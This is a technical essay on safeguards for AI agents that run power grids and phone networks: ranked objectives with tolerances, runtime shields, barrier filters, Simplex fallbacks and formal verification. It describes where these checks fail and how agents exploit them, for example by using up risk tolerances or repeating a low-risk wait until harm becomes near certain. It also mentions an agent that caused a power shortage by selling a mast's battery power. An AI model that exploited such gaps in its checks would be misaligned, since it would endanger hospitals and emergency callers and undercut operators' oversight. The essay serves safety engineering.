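The standard remedy is a tolerance, which makes the agent treat policies as equally safe if their risks are close enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a fixed threshold from a fixed distance to the best option, and Skalse and colleagues suggest a proportion. The choice determines how much risk the agent may take:

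| Tolerance | Quiet night, lowest possible risk 0.9 in a billion | Storm, lowest possible risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
| any risk up to 0.1% counts as safe | 0.1% | 5%, because no policy qualifies and the agent takes the lowest risk |
| within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| within 20% of the lowest | 1.08 in a billion | 6% |

All three keep ordinary calls running on the quiet night. But the first two also let the agent raise the risk that night to about a million times the minimum, for any gain in revenue, however small.

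A tolerance therefore brings the trade-off back, because the agent can accept harm to the protected service, up to the tolerance, in exchange for any gain elsewhere. No gain can justify harm beyond the tolerance. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a proof by Pineda and others that a constrained decision process can be rewritten as a series of ranked problems with tolerances. An agent with ranked goals will therefore tend to use up its tolerance, just as an agent under an average limit tends to use up that limit.

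Small tolerances also add up. Skalse and colleagues show that if the agent applies a tolerance τ at every decision and discounts the future by γ, the total loss on the first goal can reach τ ÷ (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 failed calls per decision can total one failed call. The same bound holds for the second goal, but later goals have no bound without further assumptions.

### When the hospital can't be spared

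In the 45 MW shortage, disconnecting the homes and the data center frees only 40 MW, so a program with a hard constraint against disconnecting the hospital finds no solution. Depending on its code, it might stop with an error or repeat its last plan. If nothing else sheds enough load, the hospital may lose power along with everyone else. The ranked agent disconnects all three feeders, including the hospital's, because no other plan sheds enough.

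How well the ranking works depends on how it measures harm. Suppose each site can reduce part of its demand, at a cost proportional to the reduction. An agent that minimizes the megawatts taken from the hospital takes all the power from the other two sites and 5 MW from the hospital, at a cost of 85.

Now suppose the first goal records only whether the hospital loses any power. All plans fail that goal equally, so the agent chooses by cost. Cutting the hospital's power costs the least per megawatt, so the agent cuts all 10 MW and leaves the data center with 5 MW, at a cost of 78. This saves $7,000 but leaves the hospital with no power. The two-number objective in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* has a similar gap. It treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so once harm is certain, the agent has no reason to limit it.

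The designer must also choose whether to minimize total harm or the harm at the worst moment. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) presents a method that can rank the worst moment first. With that ranking, an agent would choose three hours at half power for the hospital over one hour with none, although the total loss is larger. This choice suits a hospital that can run its essential equipment on half power.

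### A published order for breaking constraints

Australia's electricity market already uses a ranking to resolve conflicts. The market operator, AEMO, runs software that sets each generator's output. According to its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024), the software breaks conflicting constraints in a pre-defined order, so it always finds a physically feasible solution. For example, it cuts power to customers before it exceeds certain safety limits on network equipment. Under the *Constraint Relaxation Procedure* (2017), if a result breaks constraints, AEMO can relax them and run the calculation again, using the same penalty factors to set priorities.

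The software imitates the ranking with penalties. The penalty for breaking a constraint is its factor multiplied by the market's price cap and by the number of megawatts by which the constraint is broken. AEMO's security instructions to a generator have a factor of 755. Two lower-ranked constraints, on the output the generator's owner has fixed and on its available capacity, have factors of 380 and 370. Those add up to 750, so the security instruction narrowly outweighs both together.

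The ranking also applies only per megawatt. Breaking the instruction by 1 MW adds a penalty of 755, while breaking the 380 constraint by 2 MW adds 760. If the software had to choose between the two, it would break the instruction, even though the instruction ranks higher. A program that solved for each goal in turn would not have this weakness.

### Who decides between a hospital, a compressor and a pump?

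The order matters most when an agent can't satisfy every constraint. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Giuseppi and Pietrabissa, 2020) describes a controller that satisfies constraints in order until it reaches one it can't satisfy, reduces the harm on that one, and ignores the rest. If a hospital ranks first and a water pump second, and the hospital must lose some power, the controller might disconnect the pump even when another plan would keep it running and be just as good for the hospital. An agent following a full ranking would choose the plan that keeps the pump running.

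Ranking sites can also endanger the sites at the top of the list. Suppose the list puts the gas compressor from the earlier example last because no patient depends on it directly. The agent disconnects it first, the power station runs out of gas, and the agent may then have to cut off the hospital and the pump. Ranking outcomes is safer. If the first goal is to keep the hospital powered for the next 24 hours, an agent with an accurate world model will keep the compressor running because the hospital's power depends on it.

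The choice between the hospital and the pump is harder because people need both. If the whole hospital ranks above the pump, a town could lose its water so that the hospital's parking lot stays lit. The list could instead rank operating rooms and intensive care first, enough water for drinking and firefighting second, and the rest of the hospital third. This requires controlling the hospital's circuits separately. It also makes the list longer, so with a tolerance, the third level would already fall outside the bound that Skalse and colleagues prove.

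No engineering test can show whose need is greater. If public authorities don't set the ranking, whoever programs the agent will, perhaps without noticing. Setting it beforehand also lets people prepare. For example, a hospital that knows part of its power supply ranks below the water pumps can buy a larger generator.

AEMO's schedule is a useful precedent for the process, although it covers technical limits rather than the choice between a hospital and a pump. AEMO has consulted on changes to it under the National Electricity Rules. Publishing a priority order for essential services might help saboteurs or encourage companies to lobby for a higher place, but a regulator could publish the categories and keep the map of feeders secret.

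Any fixed priority order will sometimes be wrong, and AEMO can change its factors when they produce unreasonable results in real time. People should keep the authority to make such changes, because an AI agent that can reorder the list could also rank a hospital last.

When no permitted action exists, the agent should follow the published order and do the least harm to the highest-ranked service. It should also alert the operator and the affected sites, and record which limits it broke. In the 45 MW case, even a few minutes' warning would help the hospital prepare to switch to its generators. Once the shortage falls to 40 MW, the agent should reconnect the hospital, however much that harms the data center. The operator needs to find out why no permitted action was left, because the agent may have caused the shortage itself, as did the agent that sold a phone mast's battery power.

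## Can an independent checker block harmful actions in time?

Penalties, limits and rankings all work through the agent's objective, so they protect callers and patients only as well as the agent has learned to follow them. A shield is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces harmful ones, whatever the agent's objective is. It has to look far enough ahead to predict harm, finish checking before the action is due, and have a safe fallback for when it blocks an action.

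### A battery that never runs empty

Suppose a phone mast has an 8 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery. After a power cut, emergency service uses 2 kWh an hour, and the operator promises to keep that service running for three hours. While the mains is on, an agent may sell 2 kWh an hour to the grid.

A simple checker might refuse any sale that would leave the battery empty an hour later. Starting from a full battery, the agent makes three sales, and the level falls to 6, then 4, then 2 kWh. The checker refuses only the fourth sale. If the mains fails then, the mast has power for one hour instead of the promised three. The checker worked as designed, because the battery never ran empty while the mains was on, but the second sale had already broken the promise.

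The mast needs 6 kWh to cover three hours. A correct shield therefore blocks any sale that would leave less than 6 kWh, and the agent can sell only once.

Here anyone can find the limit by multiplying two by three. In a network with many interacting parts, a program has to compute it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual method, which for the mast works like this:

1. Write the rule as a safety automaton, a list of situations that records how close the system is to breaking the rule. Here the situations are "mains on", "three hours of service owed", "two hours owed", "one hour owed", "promise kept" and "promise broken".
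2. Combine the automaton with the world model. With five battery levels (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 kWh) and six situations, the mast has 30 combined states.
3. Mark the states where the promise is broken. Then work backwards, marking every state from which some event can lead to a marked state whatever the agent does. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
4. Permit an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever event comes next.

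The promise is broken once the battery is empty with service still owed. Ignoring recharging for now, the backward search marks these states:

| Round | Marked while the mains is on | Marked during a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 kWh with any service owed |
| 1 | 0 kWh | 2 kWh with two or three hours owed |
| 2 | 2 kWh | 4 kWh with three hours owed |
| 3 | 4 kWh | none |
| 4 | none | none |

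The unmarked states form the safe set. With the mains on, these are 6 and 8 kWh, so the shield allows a sale that takes the mast from 8 to 6 kWh and blocks one that takes it from 6 to 4. Every state in the safe set has at least one action that keeps the mast in the set, so a mast that starts there never has to leave.

A checker could instead simulate the future before each action, but the simulation has to run long enough to reach the harm. If the agent sells at 6 kWh and the mains fails an hour later, the mast runs out of power in the fourth hour. A checker that simulated only three hours would approve the sale. So would one that assumed the mains stays on, however long its simulation ran.

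The rule also needs a deadline. A shield can enforce "every emergency call connects within ten seconds", because a ten-second record is enough to show a violation. It can't enforce "every emergency call eventually connects" in the same way, because a call might still connect however long the caller has waited.

### Checking before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. With 6 kWh in the battery, a pre-shield would offer the agent only "hold", while a post-shield would let the agent propose a sale and then replace it with "hold".

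A pre-shield works only with an agent that can accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common learning algorithms can. A post-shield works with any agent, including one whose supplier won't reveal how it works.

Post-shields can distort an agent's training. If the agent proposes a sale and the shield replaces it with a hold, the training software may credit the result to the sale. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that the shield actually took. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) describe a related problem in which an agent keeps proposing a profitable but forbidden action because nothing in its training discourages this. Their method gives every blocked action a value of zero, so the agent learns to prefer permitted ones.

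The designer of a post-shield also has to choose what replaces a blocked action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists three options: a fixed action such as doing nothing, the safest action available, or the safe action that the agent itself rates highest. Doing nothing is safe for the mast as long as the battery holds at least 6 kWh, but it may not be safe on a damaged grid.

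### A grid where doing nothing was not safe

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on a small simulated grid after forcing a line out of service. A run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and vetoed it if any line would carry too much power. Averaged over 20 runs, the results were:

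| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line load, as a multiple of the limit | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Shielded | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical and shielded | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the agent's survival time, but lines still reached 14% over their limit, which the shield was meant to prevent. Malik describes safety in this design as an invariant, but the table contradicts that.

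Much of the gap probably arose because the shield replaced vetoed actions with "do nothing", as the paper's appendix reports. When a line fails, its power shifts to the remaining lines, which can overload unless someone acts. The shield could block a harmful action but had no safe action to replace it with. It also looked only one step ahead, and an overload can take longer than that to develop. Malik suggests longer simulations as future work.

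In the hierarchical agent, a trained policy chooses either to do nothing or to disconnect one line, and a lower layer checks whether the move is feasible. The shield intervened in about one of every four runs, so the good result seems to come mostly from the agent itself. The outage test did not include a hierarchical agent without a shield, which would have shown whether this is true.

This evidence is weak. The paper has a single author, and its text still contains a note to replace two figures with the real charts. On a larger grid, without the forced outages, the unshielded agent also survived all 200 steps, with a peak load of 0.88. Adding only the safety filter raised the peak to 0.91.

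The paper is also unclear about what the shield checked. Its formulas and appendix mention only line loads, but another passage says the shield also checked for actions that would cut off part of the grid. If it checked only line loads, it could have let an agent disconnect the only line to a hospital, because doing so might have reduced the load on other lines. Neither version gives a hospital priority over other customers, so the designer would have to add the hospital's supply to what the shield checks.

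### Allowing a small risk

The mast's shield treats very unlikely events the same as likely ones. A full battery lasts only four hours, so if the operator promised four hours of service instead of three, the shield would reserve the whole battery and block every sale. If the operator promised five hours, no state would be safe.

A probabilistic shield is less strict. It permits an action if the risk is no higher than a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action a in state s as:

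risk(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′)

"Lowest achievable" means that the calculation assumes perfectly safe behavior after this one action, so the threshold is much weaker than it looks.

Suppose the mast's battery is empty and can recharge at 2 kWh an hour, and a three-hour power cut has a 0.1% chance of starting in any given hour. If the agent waits one more hour and then recharges to 6 kWh, a power cut could start when the battery holds only 0, 2 or 4 kWh, so the risk of the mast losing power is about 0.3%. A shield with δ = 0.5% permits the wait, just as it would have permitted every sale that emptied the battery. The calculation is the same an hour later, so the agent may keep waiting. If it waits all year, the chance of at least one power cut is 99.98%, and the mast will have no power when the first one starts.

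*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this weakness with a risky action that is acceptable once but that the shield permits at every step. The article still favors shields that don't track past risks, because those that do tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

Goodall and Belardinelli restore an overall guarantee by giving each step its own threshold, with the thresholds adding up to no more than a total ε. If the operator accepts a 1% risk for the year and divides it equally among 8,760 hours, each hour gets about one part in 876,000, and the shield refuses every sale below 6 kWh. A less wasteful version starts with the full 1% and subtracts the immediate risk of each step. Selling from 6 to 4 kWh and then recharging carries a risk of 0.1%, so the agent could do this about ten times a year.

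*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can relax its threshold as an agent becomes more proficient, which helps during training. Relaxing the threshold would be a bad idea when the shield is meant to guarantee priority for emergency calls, because the agent would gain extra freedom by performing well on ordinary days and might use it during a storm.

Some tolerance can improve performance a lot. In a demonstration from the same article, an agent flew a simulated delivery drone past buildings in gusty wind. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long detour. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, the agent learned faster and earned more reward, and the drone took a shorter route. It still stayed slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone did.

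All these calculations need a world model, and the next section covers what happens when that model is wrong. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safe set from records of a system's behavior. The estimate is deliberately small so that, with a stated confidence, it contains only states from which the system can probably be kept safe for N steps. The method needs an initial set that engineers already trust. Its guarantee doesn't automatically cover a shield that keeps revising itself with reused data, so an operator would need each revision certified separately.

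### Barrier functions

Grid frequency changes continuously, so a table of states suits it poorly. Engineers use a barrier function instead. Let h(x) measure how far state x is inside a limit, so that h is positive inside, zero at the limit and negative outside. The controller must satisfy this inequality at every moment:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

Here α is a positive number. The general version replaces α × h with any suitable increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. The system can approach the limit quickly from far away, but its maximum permitted speed towards the limit falls as it gets closer and is zero at the limit. A system that starts inside the limit and always satisfies the inequality therefore stays inside.

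For the mast, h is the battery level minus 6 kWh. If α is 1 per hour, the agent may sell at up to 2 kW when the battery holds 8 kWh, 1 kW at 7 kWh, and nothing at 6 kWh. A barrier filter changes the agent's command only as much as this limit requires. At 7 kWh, it would pass a sale at 0.5 kW unchanged and cut a sale at 2 kW to 1 kW.

Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, design a filter of this type for frequency and voltage that fits around any existing grid controller. Limits can conflict, or a generator may be unable to do what they require, so the filter includes a slack ξ for each limit:

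minimize ‖u − u_agent‖² + κ × ‖ξ‖², where the command u may miss each barrier inequality by at most ξ

The slack means the filter always has an answer, but the full guarantee holds only while every ξ is zero. The paper also bounds how far the system can exceed the limit when any ξ is nonzero.

Because the second term is a penalty, the filter accepts a small violation whenever it corrects the agent, even if a fully safe command exists. By the paper's formula for a single limit, a filter on the mast with κ = 99 would let through 1% of the excess each time. An agent that always tried to sell at 2 kilowatts would bring the battery down to about 5.98 kWh. The operator could correct for this by setting the limit slightly above 6 kWh.

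Delays inside the equipment cause a harder problem. In the test grids that Albustami and colleagues use, a command to a generator passes through three stages before it changes the frequency, and through four or five before it changes the voltage. A correction made when the voltage is already close to its limit may come too late. Their filter therefore also restricts how fast the rate of change can change, so it starts correcting earlier.

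### A stronger test on a simulated grid

In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) offer much better evidence than the line-outage experiment. They put a barrier filter on each inverter in a standard test grid with 39 connection points. Each filter measures only the frequency at its own location, so it can keep working if communication with the rest of the grid fails.

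The test suddenly raised demand at three places by a total of 525 MW. The filters had to keep the frequency at the inverters within 0.07 Hz of normal, a tenth of the drop at which the first relays in Texas used to disconnect feeders. They kept it within that range at every inverter, both in a simplified model and in a detailed simulation of the electronics. Without the filters, the frequency fell below the range at several inverters. The filters also worked when inverters outnumbered conventional generators by seven to three.

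The filters failed when the inverters could not deliver enough power. In another run, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese capped the inverters' output. Two inverters reached the cap, and the frequency at one of them fell below the band. An agent that had committed the inverters' full output to the electricity market would also leave the filters with no spare power to use. The filters therefore need some output held in reserve, much as emergency calls need free channels.

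A frequency filter makes it less likely that anyone will be disconnected, but it doesn't give a hospital priority over a shopping center. If the disturbance is too large and the relays act, whether the hospital stays connected depends on which feeders have relays.

Engineers could use similar filters on slower decisions. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) suggests that a filter could check the automatic commands that adjust generators' output and change any that would overload a line. The paper also warns that frequency measurements are noisy, and that calculating a rate of change from them amplifies the noise. A filter might then respond to a fall in frequency that isn't happening, or smooth the signal so heavily that it responds late to a real one.

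### Simplex and the fallback controller

It is hard to prove that a trained neural network is safe, but it may be easier to prove this for a simple controller. The Simplex architecture, which Goodall and Belardinelli name as a forerunner of shielding, combines a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. The complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a switch hands control to the simple one when there is danger. Engineers need safety proofs only for the simple controller and the switch.

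*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a modern version. The designer finds a home set, a group of safe states in which the fallback controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each of the agent's actions, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the fallback controller then ran for up to N steps. If the system would stay safe throughout and reach the home set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over at once.

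For the mast, the fallback controller could stop all sales and recharge the battery, and its home set would be every charge level of 6 kWh or more.

The shield predicts with a model that learns from experience and estimates its own uncertainty. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and steering around obstacles. By the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations on any task, but it had some earlier, while the predictions were still poor. An operator would therefore have to do the early training in a simulator.

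When Goodall and Belardinelli ran trained agents without the shield, the agents still broke the rules. An operator therefore could not safely remove the shield just because a year had passed without violations.

The proof also guarantees less safety than the tests showed. For a simulated hopping robot, the shield allowed a risk of one in 10,000 at each step. Over 1,000 steps, these risks can add up to 10%, so the proof guarantees only a 90% chance of staying safe.

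The robot's shield was so cautious that it intervened at every step. The home set was too small for any of the agent's actions to pass, so although the robot never fell and earned full marks for survival, the fallback controller was in control throughout. An operator should therefore record how often a shield intervenes. A shield that always intervenes makes the agent useless, and a sudden rise in interventions may mean that the agent is facing conditions it wasn't trained for.

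### What the fallback should do outside the safe set

Sometimes the system is already outside the safe set and no action is safe. After a three-hour power cut, a mast that started with a full battery has 2 kWh left. If the mains comes back and then fails again within the hour, the operator can't keep the promise.

In such states, Pranger and Könighofer's tool offers the agent only the least risky actions. With the probabilities used above, recharging immediately carries a risk of 0.1%, waiting an hour 0.2%, and selling the last 2 kWh 0.3%, so the agent has to recharge.

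A shield built for the worst case may let the agent sell the last of the battery. If it assumes that the mains can fail again at any moment, every action has a risk of 100%, so selling ties with recharging as the least risky action and the shield allows it. The designer can make recharging rank above selling by having the shield compare how many hours of service each action would leave, in the same way that a ranked agent counts the megawatts taken from a hospital.

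*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for phone networks that first corrects actions breaking simple written rules. For service targets that depend on the state of the network, the shield can then replace an action with the past decision made in the most similar situation. It considers only past decisions after which violations stayed within the operator's tolerance.

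This is reasonable for ordinary traffic, where the store will usually contain a similar situation. In a flood, the closest match may be a busy Friday evening, and a decision that was safe then may not be safe now. For emergency calls, a fixed fallback is easier to check. The shield could restore the full reserve of channels and refuse new ordinary calls until the agent proposes something safe.

### Checking before the deadline

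A shield can block a harmful action only if it finishes checking before the action takes effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* places runtime shields and fallback controllers in the near-real-time controller, where programs act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and leaves formal verification to the slower controller. When programs act every 10 milliseconds, the shield has less than 10 milliseconds to check each action.

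Grid frequency leaves about as little time. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese varied how quickly their filters responded and saw no violations up to a time constant of about 12 milliseconds. With slower filters, the frequency began to leave the allowed band, and did so sooner in the detailed simulation than in the simplified one. A designer who tested only the simplified model could have chosen a filter that was too slow.

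The easiest way to meet a short deadline is to do the work beforehand. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer calculates the risk of every action in every state once and stores the results, so the shield only has to look up a number. But the tool has to list each state separately, which limits it to small systems. Its demonstrations are simple games on a grid of squares.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of cells. A cell with 100 channels can hold 5,151 combinations of ordinary and emergency calls. Two neighboring cells have about 26.5 million combinations, and three have about 137 billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, so even three cells may be too many.

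Designers can shrink the problem by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, a clear network rule that lets emergency calls preempt ordinary ones makes the shield much easier to build, because the shield doesn't need to track how many ordinary calls are in progress. Each cell then has only 101 states, one for each possible number of emergency calls, and three cells together have about a million.

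Deadlines further enlarge the problem because the automaton has to count time steps. In one of the video-game tests in *RECREG*, a rule that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver needed 31 automaton states. The earlier rule for a patient with a four-hour ventilator battery says that a feeder must never be off for more than three hours at a time. If the shield checks this every minute, the automaton needs about 180 states. For 45 feeders with separate clocks, the number of combined states has more than 100 digits. The designer could give each feeder its own small shield, but then several shields might require power at the same time when there isn't enough for all of them.

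A shield can also do its calculations when each decision comes up. In the method that Goodall and Belardinelli tested on the hopping robot, the time for each check grows in proportion to the number of steps the fallback controller is given to recover. A shield that simulates many possible futures multiplies that time by the number of simulations. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 simulations with no failures. At 100 steps each, that is three million simulated steps for a single decision, far too many to run in 10 milliseconds.

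A checker has more time when the agent is slower. A language model may take a second to write a proposed network configuration, and the operator can usually wait several more seconds or minutes for a check. That may be enough time for long simulations, which are impossible when checking a radio controller.

If a check is late, the system should treat it as a refusal. If it lets the action through by default, the protection will tend to disappear in a disaster, when the network is in unusual states and checks take longest. The fallback action must be ready before the check begins, because there will be no time to compute one after a late check.

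## What can be proved about the system, and what does the proof assume?

A shield has to finish checking each action before it takes effect. Engineers can do some of the checking long in advance by proving that a whole class of situations is safe. Such a proof can cover a network's configuration, a trained controller, or a controller and the infrastructure running together. Every proof relies on assumptions about equipment, demand and failures, and only evidence from the real system can show whether they are true.

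### Will emergency calls still have a route if a link fails?

Routers, the devices that pass traffic across a network, choose routes by exchanging messages with their neighbors. Each router follows a configuration file that can run to thousands of lines. A configuration verifier reads these files and works out where traffic will go, without touching the live network.

If two routes to an emergency answering center share no link, a single broken link can cut only one of them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Distributed Routing Configurations Using Selective Symbolic Simulation* (2024) uses the general version: if k + 1 routes share no link, at least one survives any k link failures. The routers also have to switch to a surviving route. A router can do this immediately with backup rules set in advance, but without information about what has failed further along. According to *Complexity of Perfect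 and Ideal Resilience Verification in Fast Re-Route Networks* (2026), such rules can always handle one link failure if the network stays connected, but they may need to take account of where the traffic came from to handle two.

Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues (2026), in *CB-VER*, present a verifier that checks a network piece by piece. For each router, an engineer describes two sets of routes: those the router might use at any moment, and those that are acceptable once the network has settled. To prove that every router ends up with a route to the answering center, the software does the following:

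1. It confirms that no message from a neighbor can give a router a route outside the first set.
2. It confirms that every route in the second set meets the requirement.
3. It marks each link where an acceptable route at one end always produces an acceptable route at the other, whatever the receiving router was using before.
4. It confirms that the marked links lead from the answering center to every router.

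If the marked links still reach every router after the removal of any k of them, the requirement survives any k link failures.

CB-VER can check many routers and links at the same time, so it proved each of four properties of an artificial 2,000-router network within 20 minutes. A verifier that treated the network as one large problem failed to prove one of these properties for 180 routers in 24 hours. In a 13-router network spanning three continents, CB-VER could not prove that Hong Kong would keep its route to Houston if the link from Seattle to Tokyo failed. An operator would want to know this before letting an agent take links out of service.

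Other verifiers simulate the routers. Batfish can analyze thousands of devices within minutes, according to *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023). *S2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) spread the simulation over several servers and handled 10,000 routers and a billion routes within two hours. A simulation represents the routers more faithfully but covers only one combination of failures at a time. Verifiers that reason about all link failures together support fewer router features, and many can't handle more than a few hundred devices.

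### What a routing proof leaves out

CB-VER's proof about failures covers broken links but assumes that every router keeps working. Two routes that share no link can still pass through the same gateway, and a locked gateway blocked emergency calls at Optus. To survive the loss of any one device, the routes must share no device either.

The proof also doesn't establish how long routers take to settle on acceptable routes. It shows only that they eventually will if nothing else changes. If this takes two minutes rather than two seconds, a caller may hang up before then.

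The model of each router may also be wrong, because manufacturers interpret the same standards differently. Wang and colleagues describe a command that deletes private network numbers from a route. Some manufacturers' equipment deletes all of them, while other equipment deletes only those before the first public number. One large service provider attributed 30% of its incidents to such differences. Batfish's *Validating the validator* (2020) calls predicting a network's behavior from its configuration "super challenging".

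Even when the model is correct, the result depends on what the engineer asked the verifier to check. Zhang and colleagues tested the verifier CB-VER on the configuration of Internet2, a real wide-area network with 293 routers and external neighbors. It found three violations of a rule about which routes the network may share with outsiders. An older verifier, Timepiece, passed the network on the same rule because its specification excluded certain locations. The violations may not be real faults, since the live network may have restrictions that the model lacks. But an operator who hears that a network has passed should ask which parts of it the specification covered.

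### Bounding what a neural network can do

A neural network has no readable rules to check, but it is a long chain of simple formulas. Many networks use the function ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network sets the number of reserved channels from the load u, which lies between 0 and 1:

reserve = 5 − ReLU(u) + ReLU(u)

The last two terms cancel, so the reserve is always 5. A verifier that uses interval bounds cannot prove this because it keeps only the lowest and highest value of each term, here 0 and 1. It combines the worst cases to get 5 − 1 + 0 = 4, although the two terms can never take those values together. The resulting bound, a reserve of at least 4, is correct but too weak for an operator who needs 5.

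Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula. For a layer with weights W and constants b, let m be the midpoints of the input ranges and h half their widths:

lowest output = ReLU(W × m + b − |W| × h)

highest output = ReLU(W × m + b + |W| × h)

Here |W| is W without its minus signs. In the example, each term has a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.5, which gives 5 − 1 and 5 + 1. The calculation is very fast, but in a large network the ranges can widen at every layer.

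The verifier can prove a higher minimum reserve, 4.5, by treating loads from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 separately. A method called CROWN instead bounds each ReLU with straight lines. Since u is never negative here, ReLU(u) equals u, and the verifier finds that the reserve is 5 − u + u = 5. In a real network, many ReLUs have inputs that can be negative or positive, so the straight-line bounds are not exact and the verifier may still have to split the problem many times.

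Neural network verification is now an established field. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition had eight teams, 16 regular sets of test problems and nine extended sets.

### How far the voltage can stray

Grid operators regularly calculate the cheapest safe output for each power station. A neural network can approximate the answer thousands of times faster than the usual software, but its answer may break a voltage or line limit. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers to predict the voltage at every bus, a connection point on the grid. They trained some networks normally and others with an extra penalty on the worst case that the verification tool CROWN could not rule out.

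The table shows how far the voltage can go outside its permitted range, as a share of normal voltage. The test results are for the networks trained with the extra penalty:

| Buses | Neurons per layer | Worst case in 5,000 tests | Proved limit, ordinary training | Proved limit, extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 0% | 344% | 13% |
| 118 | 100 | 2% | 132% | 38% |
| 300 | 150 | 8% | 273% | 37% |
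| 793 | 250 | 5% | 5,300% | 35% |

The extra penalty let the verifier prove much tighter bounds, but they are still too loose to protect equipment. For the 793-bus grid, the true worst case lies between 5% and 35%. Part of that range may be looseness like the gap between 4 and 5 in the small example, because the verifier stopped after a few minutes. Giraud and colleagues describe all the operating limits as verified, meaning they calculated a guaranteed maximum violation for each. They proved that no line would ever be overloaded only for the 57-bus grid.

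The proofs assume that every power line is working and that each load stays between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, so they don't cover a fallen line or a heat wave that pushes a load to 110%.

They also don't cover whether each customer gets enough power. In the 793-bus case, the predicted voltages implied a total supply within 1.3% of demand, but the figure for an individual load was off by about 15% on average. The extra penalty had raised that error from about 10% under ordinary training. A hospital could be one of those loads, so to support a priority guarantee, the verifier would have to bound the shortfall at the hospital's own bus.

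Exact methods avoid loose bounds but take longer. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) gave its solver up to six hours per problem on grids of 57 to 1,354 buses. Interval bounds work on much larger grids. Tekeler and colleagues applied them to a planning problem on a grid of 8,316 buses with thousands of possible single-line failures, without a neural network. But their result bounds a plan's total economic value, which treats an overloaded line as a cost like any other. A plan with a good proven value could therefore still overload the line to a hospital.

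### Checking each answer instead of the whole network

In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) check each answer as it is produced, because they consider proofs about a whole neural network computationally demanding and too pessimistic. One neural network produces a plan for the power stations, and another produces a lower limit on the cost of any plan. If the plan costs $101,000 and the lower limit is $100,000, the plan is at most 1% more expensive than the best one, even if the best one is never found. If the gap is too large, ordinary software solves the problem instead.

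On a 9,241-bus grid model, the neural networks and their fallback together ran more than 1,000 times faster than the ordinary software alone and guaranteed a cost within 2% of the lowest possible. Because of the fallback, the guarantee holds even if the networks are poorly trained. But it again concerns cost, which includes a large penalty for overloaded lines. For a protected service, the operator would need a similar check on the megawatts delivered to it.

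### Four checks that cover every sequence of calls

Operators ultimately want to know that a promise will hold however long the agent runs. An invariant can prove this without examining every possible history. Consider again the cell with ten lines, two of them reserved and no preemption. Let o be the number of ordinary calls in progress and e the number of emergency calls. The network accepts an ordinary call only if o + e is at most 7. The invariant is that o never exceeds 8:

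- At the start there are no calls, so o is 0.
- When the network accepts an ordinary call, o is at most 7 beforehand and therefore at most 8 afterwards.
- When an emergency call arrives, o doesn't change.
- When a call ends, o falls or stays the same.

No step can break the invariant, so it holds after any number of steps. The earlier guarantee about two simultaneous emergency calls depends on this invariant.

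This kind of proof needs a statement that excludes states where a future failure is unavoidable. "No emergency call has failed so far" is true at the start but too weak, because it can also be true when a cell is full of ordinary calls and the next emergency call is bound to fail. A shield's safe set does exclude such states, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls that set inductive because the agent can always stay inside it. CB-VER's first check also proves an invariant for each router.

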